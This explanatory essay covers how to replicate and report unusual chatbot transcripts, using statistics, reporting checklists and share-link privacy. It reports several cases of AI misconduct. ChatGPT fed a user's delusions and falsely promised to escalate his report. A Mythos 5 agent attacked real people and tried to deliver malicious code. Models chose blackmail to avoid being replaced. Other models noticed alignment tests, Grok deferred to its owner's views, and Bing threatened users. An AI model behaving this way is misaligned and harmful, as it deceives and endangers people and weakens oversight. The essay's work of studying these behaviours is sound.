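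Anyone who repeats the whole conversation has to decide what to do about the user's later messages. If the user wrote "Why would that frighten you?", the message makes no sense after a reply that didn't mention fear, and it puts the idea of fear into the context. Keeping the old messages makes the runs comparable, but each run becomes less coherent as it goes on. Writing new ones by hand is slow, and the writer may steer the model without meaning to.

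The other option is a simulated user who follows a written description. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis to test several chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model discouraged them. With this approach, each chatbot's replies influence the conversation from the start, but the result depends on how closely the invented user resembles real ones.

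### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

For about three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks believed, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness and that Google's Gemini helped him abandon these beliefs.

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analyzed the transcript for The New York Times. They also had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continue the conversation from various points, and both replied much as ChatGPT had. According to Longreads' summary, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, suggested as a possible reason that a chatbot in a long conversation can have difficulty recognizing that it has wandered into absurd territory and correcting course.

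The newspaper replayed the conversation from a fixed opening that already contained a great deal of enthusiasm from ChatGPT. The result is good evidence that the other two models would have kept the delusion going, but weak evidence that they would have started it, since neither had written the earlier replies. Gemini, for example, went along with the delusion when given this conversation, but helped Brooks out of it when he consulted Gemini himself.

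Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the complete logs with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to "escalate this conversation internally".

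Adler scored the recorded conversation and didn't generate new replies. The full log includes the dull messages, so nobody can object that a journalist picked the worst lines. But it is still a single conversation, and Adler came to it because the case was already prominent. A count from it can show how persistently ChatGPT encouraged Brooks, but not how many other users had a similar experience.

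### What a count implies about the rate

A tester can turn round the formula for the chance of at least one hit, to find how high the rate p could still be after n samples without one. The usual limit is the rate at which n straight misses would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a behavior appears in none of 20 runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 14 per cent, so the test could have missed a behavior that occurs in one reply out of eight. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent requires 300 runs in which the behavior never appears.

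When there are some hits, the count gives both a lower and an upper bound on the rate. The ranges in the table come from the exact binomial method, whose ranges contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

| Result | Rates it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 14% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 0 to 1% |
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| 14 of 100 | 8% to 22% |
| 140 of 1,000 | 12% to 16% |

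To halve the width of a range, a tester needs roughly four times as many samples.

These ranges assume independent samples, and replies to the same wording aren't independent evidence about other wordings. If a tester tries ten paraphrases ten times each and gets ten hits, all from one paraphrase, "10 per cent of replies" hides the real finding, which is that one paraphrase in ten triggers the remark every time. Survey statisticians correct for this with

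effective sample size = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of replies per wording and ρ measures how alike the replies to one wording are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With 100 replies, ten per wording and ρ at 0.5, the effective sample size is about 18. More wordings with fewer replies each would be a better use of the same budget, if the claim is about proofreading requests in general.

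### Comparing two conditions in the invented example

In the invented example, a reader wants to know whether the saved memory about the poster's fear of being replaced by AI causes the remark. The reader replays the proofreading request on the older model version, 20 times with the memory text and 20 times without it. The remark appears three times with the memory and never without it.

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce so uneven a split. There are three hits among 40 replies. If the memory made no difference, the probability that all three would fall in the group with the memory is

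(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.115

An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.23. If the memory had no effect, nearly one test in four would still produce a split at least this uneven.

The test was too small. With 20 replies per group and no hits in the group without the memory, the other group would need at least five hits for p to fall below 0.05. Even if the memory produced the remark 14 per cent of the time, a batch of 20 replies would contain five or more hits only about one time in seven.

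The reader therefore runs a new batch of 100 in each condition and excludes the first 40 replies, since they were the reason for running more. This time the remark appears in 14 replies with the memory and one without (p is about 0.0006). That is strong evidence that the memory text makes the remark more likely in this version. The rate with the memory is probably between 8 and 22 per cent. The one hit without the memory shows that the model can make the remark even without a note about the user's fear.

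A p-value this low would mean less if the reader had tested many possible causes and reported only the one that produced it. If the reader tests 20 irrelevant memory notes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

### The Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute replayed part of its July 2026 incident, in which an agent running Mythos 5 targeted real people outside the exercise. The agent had described them as simulated in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether better information would have stopped the agent.

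Agents on long tasks fill up their context window, so the software periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The investigators took such a summary from just before a decisive step in the attack, inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the targets were real and unrelated to the exercise, and had the model continue. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. For each model tested, they ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, for a total of 225 runs.

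Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with 16 statements in place. By the same reasoning that sets an upper limit on the rate when no sample shows a behavior, the true rate under those conditions is probably at least 89 per cent. When the investigators also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples, a drop too large to be due to chance. The model responded to an explicit prohibition, though not reliably, but hardly responded to facts from which it could have inferred the prohibition.

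The model's own summary had used words such as "persona" for real people, and the investigators replaced these with neutral words in every condition. That suits testing the effect of accurate information, but it means even the runs with no added statements didn't exactly reproduce the original context.

The same behavior has a different rate in each part of the investigation, so a quoted rate should include where the runs began. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of the original runs. It continued the attack in 100 per cent of the replays with all 16 statements, which began with the attack already under way. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at the assigned task, it went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs.

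Järviniemi and colleagues also had to allow for models that noticed the simulation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results for this reason. In the 100 scenarios, it described the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often, so the improvement may not carry over to real work. A model has far less reason to be suspicious of a replayed request to proofread a poem.

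Anthropic used a similar method on a separate incident with Mythos 5, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation.

### Why one reasoning trace cannot show a cause

Some transcripts include the model's reasoning, and readers naturally treat it as the explanation for what the model did. If a model writes that it wants to survive and then does something drastic, that wish looks like the motive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a well-known scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They then cut each trace off at each sentence in turn and generated 100 new continuations from each point.

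After a sentence is deleted, the model may express the same idea again later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared and counted the interventions this took. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four interventions.

To measure a sentence's effect, they compared the outcomes when its idea was present with the outcomes when it was absent everywhere, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

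D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes x, and the divergence is zero if they are the same. For self-preservation sentences it was roughly 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 per cent would give about 0.002. The self-preservation sentences in these traces, though the most quotable, therefore did almost nothing to produce the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

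That doesn't show that the models had no tendency towards self-preservation, because an influence can act without appearing in the text, as another of the paper's experiments demonstrates. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions, told it that a professor favored a particular wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then put increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers each time. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible for the increase. A saved memory could likewise influence a reply even if the reasoning never refers to it.

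The paper found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning usually had little effect on the outcome, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with the same intended meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A tester who wants to know whether an earlier gloomy reply led to the remark about fear should therefore have the model generate alternatives to that reply and choose a cheerful one, because a handwritten one may underestimate the effect. This can be done with any model that accepts a recorded conversation, but editing the reasoning itself generally requires an open-weight model.

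### Turning one transcript into many test conversations

A replay only tests situations close to the original conversation. Testing whether a model behaves the same way more broadly requires many different situations, which take weeks to write by hand. Anthropic has released two free tools that use other models to write them.

Petri, released in October 2025, is a tool for exploring model behavior. The researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools that the tested model calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else, or write part of the tested model's replies itself. This makes Petri good for finding strange behavior but a poor source of rates, for the same reason that a branching conversation is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and it made the tests more realistic because models had begun to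 notice that they were being tested.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring a behavior, starting from a written description of it and example transcripts if the researcher has any. One model works out what the description means and how the behavior might come about. A model then invents scenarios that could bring it out, and another acts them out with the tested model. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For a published comparison of 16 models on four behaviors, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior.

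Someone could give Bloom the invented screenshot with the description "the assistant attributes a fear of being replaced to itself during an unrelated task". Bloom tries to elicit the behavior until it succeeds or the conversation reaches a maximum number of turns. The resulting rate therefore measures how often a determined questioner gets the behavior within that many turns. Ordinary users aren't trying to get it, so their rate could be far lower.

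The rate also depends on which model plays the user. For one artificial trait, in which the model became steadily more cheerful, the gap between the altered model and the normal one was about six points with most models in that role, but one point with GPT-5. In tests of whether models favor their own work, adding a single example transcript raised the rates, probably in part because the scenarios came to resemble the example. Further examples made little difference. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the full configuration with any Bloom figure.

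Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias towards itself under nearly every setting, although the order of the other models changed with how much reasoning the evaluator did. Bloom also separated models with deliberately added quirks from normal versions in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the quirk was self-promotion, and the normal model promoted itself just as much.

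To test whether one line in a memory note matters, it is better to simply replay the conversation with and without that line. Bloom isn't suited to this because its scenarios vary between runs, so the line may not be the only thing that changes.

### How scoring errors change the rate

A person can score 40 replies by hand, but thousands usually require a judge model, which makes mistakes. Let r be the true rate, s the share of real hits that the judge catches and f the share of ordinary replies that it wrongly counts as hits. The measured rate is

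r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of real hits and wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary replies. If the true rate is 14 per cent, the measured rate is 14.3 per cent, and the errors hardly matter. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the measured rate is 2.9 per cent, nearly three times too high, and more than two thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. When a behavior is rare, someone should read every flagged reply. Reading a random sample of the unflagged replies also helps to estimate how many hits the judge misses.

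Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human scores for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, which means it put the transcripts in roughly the same order as the humans did. But a judge could match the human order perfectly and still score everything two points too high, which would push many conversations over the threshold of 7. They therefore also checked whether the judge and the humans agreed on low, medium and high scores, and found the best agreement at the two extremes. A rate based on a threshold is least reliable for borderline conversations.

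The judge can also give the same transcript different scores on different runs. When the researchers had models score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost always repeated their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal for some behaviors.

Errors that affect both conditions equally tend to shrink the difference between them, while errors that affect only one can create a difference where none exists. For example, a judge that reads "User is afraid of being replaced" in the context may start to see fear in neutral replies. When Gupta and colleagues tested models with added quirks, they did not show the judge the system prompt that contained the quirk. Anyone using a chatbot to score replies can do the same by giving it only the reply and the definition.

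### When the behavior does not come back

A failed replication has four likely explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model has changed | The dated older version still produces the behavior, and other well-documented replies from the same period also fail to reappear |
| Some context is missing | The poster's account still produces it, but other accounts don't |
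| The behavior is rare | It returns at a low rate after hundreds of runs, or unconnected people have reported it |
| The report is false | It never returns with the right version and full context, and the poster can't supply a share link or an export |

The easiest check is to have the poster repeat the request several times from the original account. If the behavior recurs only there, the tester should look for context that the other tests lacked. If it doesn't recur there either, the tester should look for an older version of the model in the API before running hundreds of samples on the new one.

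A short series of failures says little about fraud. Imagine that a checker begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a screenshot is fake. The checker also thinks it equally likely that the reply is genuine and common, appearing 30 per cent of the time, or genuine and rare, appearing 1 per cent of the time. Twenty runs then produce no hits. A common reply would almost certainly have appeared, so that possibility drops out. A rare one would have stayed hidden 82 per cent of the time. The probability of a fake rises to

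0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45 × 0.82) ≈ 0.21

so the checker should still think it much more likely that the reply was genuine but rare. An authentic share link would settle the matter better than another thousand runs.

A successful replication shows that the model can produce such a reply, but not that the original transcript is real, because a forger who knows the model well could have invented a reply that it does give. This rarely matters if the claim is about the model. But if the claim is that a particular conversation took place, as in a lawsuit, a record of that conversation is needed.

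If the company has retired the model and the poster has deleted the chat, the claim can't be tested further and remains unconfirmed. New runs on a different model can't show whether the reply was rare or invented.

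## Writing a report that others can reproduce

Many transcripts become untestable because nobody wrote down a few details while they were still available. Often only the poster can record what the app's memory contained or how many attempts the reply took, and a month later even the poster may not know. How much a poster needs to record depends on what the report claims.

### Three levels of report

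A pointer shows readers where to find the exchange. A re-runnable report also includes what they need to repeat it, and a measured report adds the results of repeating it many times.

| Level | Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Full link or log | Readers can't rule out an edited page |
| Pointer | Date | The company updates the model, and a reader who gets a different answer calls the post a fake |
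| Pointer | App or API | A reader tests the model with a different system prompt |
| Pointer | Model | A reader picks another model from the same menu |
| Re-runnable | Exact prompts | A reader tidies the wording and loses the effect |
| Re-runnable | All earlier turns | A remark that followed an hour of gloomy talk seems to come from nowhere |
| Re-runnable | Custom instructions | A reply that the user asked for looks spontaneous |
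| Re-runnable | Memory state | Readers mistake a fact about the user for a trait of the model |
| Re-runnable | System prompt, if known | Readers blame the model for a line the company wrote |
| Re-runnable | Settings | A reader tests at a temperature of 0 and never sees a reply that is rare at 1 |
| Re-runnable | Number of attempts | Readers take the oddest of 300 replies for a typical one |
| Measured | Rate | Readers can't tell one reply in three from one in a thousand |
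| Measured | Control | The poster blames a memory for a remark that is just as common without it |
| Measured | All samples | Nobody can check how the poster scored the borderline replies |

A link that opens on the chatbot company's own site is enough to support the claim that the model produced this reply once, but if the poster has pasted in a log instead, readers have to trust the poster that it is accurate.

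A report that others can re-run supports a claim about the conditions under which a behavior occurred, such as "this happened on the first try, with this memory switched on", but not a claim that it happens often. Its main advantage is that a stranger can try to prove the poster wrong.

A measured report supports a claim about how often a behavior occurs and, if the control differs in only one respect, a claim about its cause. Both claims apply only to the conditions and dates of the test. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* is a good model for wording this limit. It put 61 questions to five chatbots and concluded that its findings describe specific replies from a five-day period and don't establish a stable ranking. A claim about a lasting trait would need measured reports from many different situations.

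When a report leaves a field blank, such as custom instructions, readers can't tell whether the writer had none, didn't check, or chose not to share them. The writer can make this clear in a second by entering "none", "not checked" or "withheld".

### What existing guidelines ask for

Professional researchers who test chatbots leave out the same details. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins et al., 2025) describes a review of 137 studies of medical advice from chatbots. Fewer than 40 per cent reported key details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. In response, the paper introduces the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist of 12 items with 39 subitems. A total of 531 people rated the candidate items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list.

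CHART shares many fields with the table above. It calls for the model's name and version, the route of access, the prompts and all of the chatbot's replies. It also calls for two details that informal posters rarely think of: the city and country of the queries, and whether each prompt went into a separate chat. Location can matter when a chatbot searches the web. Separate chats matter because ten replies from one long chat aren't independent samples, since each reply becomes part of the context for the next.

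The CHART checklist has no item for the system prompt, custom instructions, memory or temperature, so an author could complete it without mentioning that the chatbot had access to months of the author's own chats. Some studies go further. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* followed CHART but defined its unit of comparison as each chatbot product "under its recorded interface configuration", rather than the model alone.

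TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, is broader. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, though many of the subitems apply only to certain kinds of study. Much of it would be little use to someone posting a single strange reply.

The closest existing guidelines for reporting transcripts come from software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the model version, its configuration, the date and every prompt. It also asks for session traces, which are logs of inputs and outputs, and for the configuration files that steer coding agents, which work much like custom instructions. If a commercial tool hides part of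 its setup, researchers must report what they can see and list the rest as a limitation. The guidelines cite evidence that changing a prompt's formatting can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, which is a good reason to copy a prompt instead of retyping it.

All of these guidelines assume a planned study. An informal post usually starts with a surprise, so unlike a study, it needs to say what the poster was trying to do at the time and how many replies they read before choosing this one. CHART doesn't need a separate item for the number of replies, because a study that publishes all its output has already disclosed it. Posters could also borrow CHART's item on conflicts of interest, which would have helped readers of the Moltbook screenshots that came from people marketing messaging apps for AI agents.

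Researchers disagree about how much to disclose. Baltes and colleagues want all prompts published, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. They contrast this with guidelines from human-computer interaction, under which authors disclose a prompt according to how central it is to their claims. Selective disclosure is less work and suits a researcher who knows which prompts matter, but someone with a puzzling transcript usually doesn't know. A forgotten memory note can look irrelevant until a test shows that it affected the reply. It is therefore safer to disclose everything that came before the reply, with the same exceptions.

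Researchers don't always follow published reporting guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies. None reported its prompts in full, one reported the system prompt, and two reported model parameters. Only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of the model and the prompting.

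Others may not get the same result even when a report discloses a lot. Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce software-engineering papers, including 18 that had used OpenAI models and published supporting material. Only five of those 18 had published enough to run, and the attempt did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five.

### Grading the Grok 4 report

Willison (2025) reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before giving its opinion on a controversial question. Other users had already noticed this, and Willison opened a paid account to try it himself. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel".

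| Field | What the post gives |
|---|---|
| Link or log | A share link, a video and a copy of the visible reasoning |
| Date | 11 July 2025 |
| App and model | Grok 4 on a SuperGrok account |
| Exact prompt | Quoted in full |
| Earlier turns | Not described, but readers can check the share link |
| Custom instructions and memory | Not stated |
| System prompt | A copy that Grok gave when asked, and its instructions for the search tool |
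| Settings | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | It worked on the first attempt |
| Rate | None |
| Control | One run with a reworded question |
| All samples | The replies to both wordings, and examples from other people |

The post tells readers what behavior to look for and gives almost everything they need to rerun the test. The missing details matter less than they would in most posts because several people got the same behavior from their own accounts. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch reproduced it and also saw it on questions about immigration and abortion. One user's saved memory or custom instructions couldn't easily explain all these results.

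Willison's report doesn't measure how often the behavior occurs, and he didn't present it as if it did. He wrote "sometimes", warned that the same prompt can produce different results, and included a counterexample in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". His success on the first attempt is weak evidence about the rate, particularly since we don't know whether he would have published a failure.

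The control is also suggestive at best. When Willison asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok wrote a long answer with a comparison table rather than the one word he requested. This fits his best guess, that Grok looked to its owner's views when someone asked for its own opinion, and xAI gave a similar explanation four days later. But he reported only one run of each wording, so the difference could be chance.

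xAI then changed the system prompt, but readers can still see from Willison's copy of the old one that the instructions he obtained didn't mention Musk. The share link is less important here, but it lets readers check what Grok searched for in Willison's chat. The post's title and its copy of the reasoning list the search terms in different orders, a trivial difference, perhaps because the title came from another user's run.

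### The cost in effort

Few people will fill in 14 fields to share a transcript or screenshot as a joke, and they don't need to. A pointer takes about a minute to write. Most of the extra work in a re-runnable report is copying text from the settings pages.

Measuring is much slower. At 20 seconds a reply, collecting 100 replies in each of two conditions by hand takes over an hour, not counting scoring. If the report is good enough for others to re-run the test, the poster can leave this work to whoever cares most about the answer. Until someone does it, the poster can make a smaller claim that doesn't depend on the measurement.

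### Shared chats in search results

A public link to the whole chat may expose more than the poster intended. In 2025, ChatGPT users could let search engines list a shared chat. They had to choose a chat to share and then tick a separate box, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. Many evidently didn't understand what the box did. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a search by Fast Company turned up nearly 4,500 conversations on Google, and a later report put the total at almost 100,000.

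OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. OpenAI's security chief said that the feature gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*). The company now says that it doesn't intend shared pages to appear in search results, but that this doesn't make a link private.

On the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users found a Google search that listed shared Claude chats too. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 appeared. Some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses (Nolan, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, 2026). Anthropic replied that nobody could guess the links, and that the chats were searchable only after someone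 had posted the links where a search engine could see them, such as on a forum or social media. Someone who posts a link there as evidence may therefore make the chat searchable.

Two conflicting instructions to search engines may have contributed. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) found both when it examined the site on 27 July. One was not to open the shared pages, and the other, placed on the pages themselves, was not to list them in results. A search engine that follows the first instruction never reads the second, and Google can list an address it finds on another site without opening the page. But Search Engine Journal couldn't establish whether the second instruction had been there before that weekend.

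By that Monday the chats had disappeared from Google, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that documents and small apps made with Claude were still there. Nolan found that many of the exposed chat links still opened. Removing a page from search results doesn't disable its link, so the owner has to turn that off as well.

In July, Claude's share button created a link that anyone could open. The default is now to invite people by email, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, and a public link is a separate choice. The invitation link opens only for the people invited, who also see the sharer's name. Someone who posts about a private chat can therefore invite one checker whom readers trust, and the checker can confirm what the chat contains without publishing it.

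### Redacting a transcript

A poster can also publish the transcript with the private parts removed. Baltes and colleagues tell researchers to anonymize personal details, replace confidential code with placeholders and clearly mark every change. In a chat transcript, the placeholder should give the subject and approximate length of the missing text, as in "about 300 words on my divorce removed here". If the text is only blacked out, readers can't judge whether it could have caused the reply.

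Better still, the poster can test whether the missing text matters by replacing the private details with invented ones and running the conversation again. If the behavior returns, the poster can publish the new version. If it doesn't return after many tries, the private details may be part of the cause, and the poster can report that without revealing them.

A poster who publishes a hash of the complete log can later show the log to a checker and prove that it hasn't changed. The poster should add a long random string to the log before computing the hash. Otherwise, if the published log leaves out something short, such as a ten-digit phone number, someone could recover it by trying all ten billion possibilities.

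### Logs that would help misuse

Sometimes the exact prompt is too dangerous to publish. If it gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, publishing it would help attackers as well as people trying to reproduce the result. The poster should then send the full log privately to the developer and publish only the model, the date, the general kind of request and the number of attempts. If the poster measured how often the prompt worked, the report can include that rate too, since it doesn't disclose the wording.

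A public share link would defeat the purpose, even if it were meant only for someone at the developer. OpenAI has a content reporting form, and some of its shared pages have an option to report the conversation. Gemini's shared pages also have a report button. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, which could save people from inventing their own format.

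When a log is disclosed only in private, the public has to trust the poster and a company that may prefer to play the problem down. Showing the log to an independent researcher can help. The poster may be able to publish more once the developer has fixed the fault, but should first check that the same prompt doesn't work on other models.

### Keeping the evidence available

Share links can stop working while people are still citing them. Public Gemini links expire after six months by default, according to Google's help page, so a link made in May 2026 would have expired by December. A Gemini link disappears sooner if the user deletes any part of the chat, or if the account's automatic deletion removes it. ChatGPT users can't set an expiry date, but a link stops working when the user deletes the conversation or the account. Deleting a shared Claude chat also removes the shared copy.

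The poster should therefore save the shared page in a public archive such as the Wayback Machine on the day of the post. An archived copy is better evidence than a file on the poster's own computer, because the poster can't alter it afterwards. The poster should also open the copy to check that it contains the replies, since an archive can save a page's frame without its text. A private export is a sensible backup.

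Any redaction should come before archiving. Anthropic warns that turning off a public link doesn't remove copies that other people or archive services have made.

### The invented screenshot as a re-runnable report

In the invented example, the poster deleted the original chat before testing the memory, which also broke the share link. Fortunately, the checker had saved the page in a public archive. The poster can now replace "All I wanted was the commas" with this:

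> On Tuesday 3 November 2026 I asked ChatApp to proofread my poem about a lighthouse. It corrected two commas, then added, "I should tell you that I'm afraid of being replaced." I asked once. The week before, it had proofread another poem without mentioning itself. The full chat is in the archived copy, with nothing removed, and my request was the first message. I used the model called "Standard" in the app's menu, before the update of 5 November. The app doesn't show temperature or reasoning effort. My custom instructions were "Use British spelling." Memory was on, and the sources under the reply included a saved note, "User is an illustrator who is afraid of being replaced by AI." The system prompt was the company's published version of 28 October. On 9 November I repeated the request ten times on the updated model with memory on, and three replies had a similar remark. In ten temporary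 chats without memory or instructions, none did. I don't know how often other people would see this.

The reader who tested the older version through the API can add a measured report that gives the counts with and without the memory note and links to a file of all 200 replies. The file should also include the 40 replies from the first, smaller test, under their own heading, so others can see what the reader left out of the count.

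## Which reporting norms prompt-exploration communities have adopted

Prompt explorers have no reporting checklist like the ones health researchers use, and nobody seems to have surveyed what they disclose. The available evidence comes from individual posts, forum rules and arguments in comment threads, where explorers usually name the model and quote at least part of the prompt. They seldom publish a full log or say how many of the model's replies they read, and readers have often had to ask for more detail.

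### The number of tries

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) contains one of the earliest and clearest disclosures of how many tries an output took. It announced GPT-2, a base model, with a selection of texts the model had written. In one, GPT-2 continues a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI put the label "machine-written, 10 tries" above the continuation. OpenAI was withholding the full model at the time, so readers couldn't draw samples of their own, and the label helped them judge how unusually good the story was for GPT-2.

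The label is slightly ambiguous. If OpenAI's staff stopped at the first story they liked, they had rejected nine others, and one in ten is a fair first estimate of how often the model wrote one that good. If they generated ten and chose the best, the other nine could have been nearly as good or much worse.

The label also doesn't cover the choice of prompts. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", because its staff had hand-chosen which samples to show. Suppose they had tried 30 prompts ten times each and shown only the best result. The label would still read "10 tries", although the story was the best of 300. OpenAI believed that its samples were "not too unrepresentative". It also estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and said that it could do badly on technical ones.

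OpenAI also released samples that nobody had picked, which gave readers a better check than the company's opinion. In the Tildes forum thread *Better language models and their implications*, a reader linked to 500 random samples and found some of them clearly worse than those in the announcement, though still extremely impressive. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 samples for each of the four sizes of GPT-2, both with and without a setting that limits the choice of tokens. The total was about two million texts, far more than any informal explorer is likely to publish.

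Gwern's screening ratios are part of the same tradition, though they were estimates for whole collections rather than counts for individual poems. No later community seems to have required explorers to report how many tries they made. Those who do report it usually mention it in passing.

### Edits and selection

Writers who work with base models often disclose that they selected and edited the text, perhaps because they consider it partly their own. For example, janus names the model used to write the essay *Language Ex Machina* (OpenAI's code-davinci-002) and gives the initial prompt, which was only the essay's first heading and one more character. They also disclose that they curated the text on Loom and made "occasional small interventions and edits". A reader therefore knows what kinds of human influence to expect, but not which words janus wrote or how many continuations they rejected.

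janus put this information behind a spoiler warning, so that readers could try the essay before learning how it came about. Several guessed anyway. One had been about 80 per cent sure after seeing janus's name and the spoiler, and others noticed that the links were dead and a quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman didn't sound like him.

The disclosure didn't satisfy everyone. The introduction asks readers to accept "on my authority" that everything in the essay is there for a reason, because the text is curated and the curator has high standards. One commenter refused, citing the invented links and quotations, and asked whether the model had written that assurance too. The question was reasonable, because janus introduces the passage as the author's own words, and the author is supposed to be code-davinci-002. When a person and a model write a text together, it needs to be unmistakable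 that the person wrote the statement about who wrote what.

Members of the Reddit forum r/aigreentext posted short stories in the style of 4chan's "greentext", written by models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers can try out prompts. According to the forum's guidance, a good post contained a screenshot taken directly from the Playground, with the AI-generated text highlighted in green or orange. The highlighting showed readers where the user's opening ended and the model's text began, but not how many stories the user had discarded.

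People who repost other people's transcripts also edit them. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reposted a collection of strange chatbot replies in *AI #1* (2023), he told readers that he had cut it for length and readability and referred them to the originals for the full text. A one-sentence note like this lets readers check what was cut, as long as the originals stay online.

### Full logs and branching trees

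The full log of a text made with Loom is the whole tree, including the branches the writer rejected. janus does not appear to have published the tree behind *Language Ex Machina*, though Loom can save a tree as a file.

The missing tree matters because janus claims most of the essay's ideas as their own, says they never told the model about them, and credits the "miraculous precision of effects possible through selection alone" for getting them into the text. The only evidence for this is janus's own description. The rejected continuations in the tree would show whether the ideas were common in what the model wrote or appeared only where janus had been selecting for them.

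More recently, at least one explorer has published a complete record. *First Cloth* (June 2026) presents stories by gpt4-base, a base version of GPT-4, with a file containing the full tree, who contributed what, and the log probability of each token. Two of the stories came from the same prompt in a single request. The first begins with the most likely token (log probability −1.88, or about 15 per cent) and became a romance. The second begins with "as" (−3.78, or about 2 per cent) and became a sadder story about a boy and a loom that turns into a computer. A reader who saw only the second could easily take it for the model's typical response to the prompt, even though its first word was an unlikely one.

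Chatbot transcripts usually come with little supporting information. In February 2023 Microsoft let people on a waiting list try a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and users soon posted exchanges in which it insulted or threatened them. The LessWrong user evhub gathered 11 of these in *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), each with a link to the original post. evhub wasn't certain that all of them were real, so included only examples with screenshots. The examples also shared faults, such as a peculiar repetitiveness, that evhub thought a person would find hard to fake.

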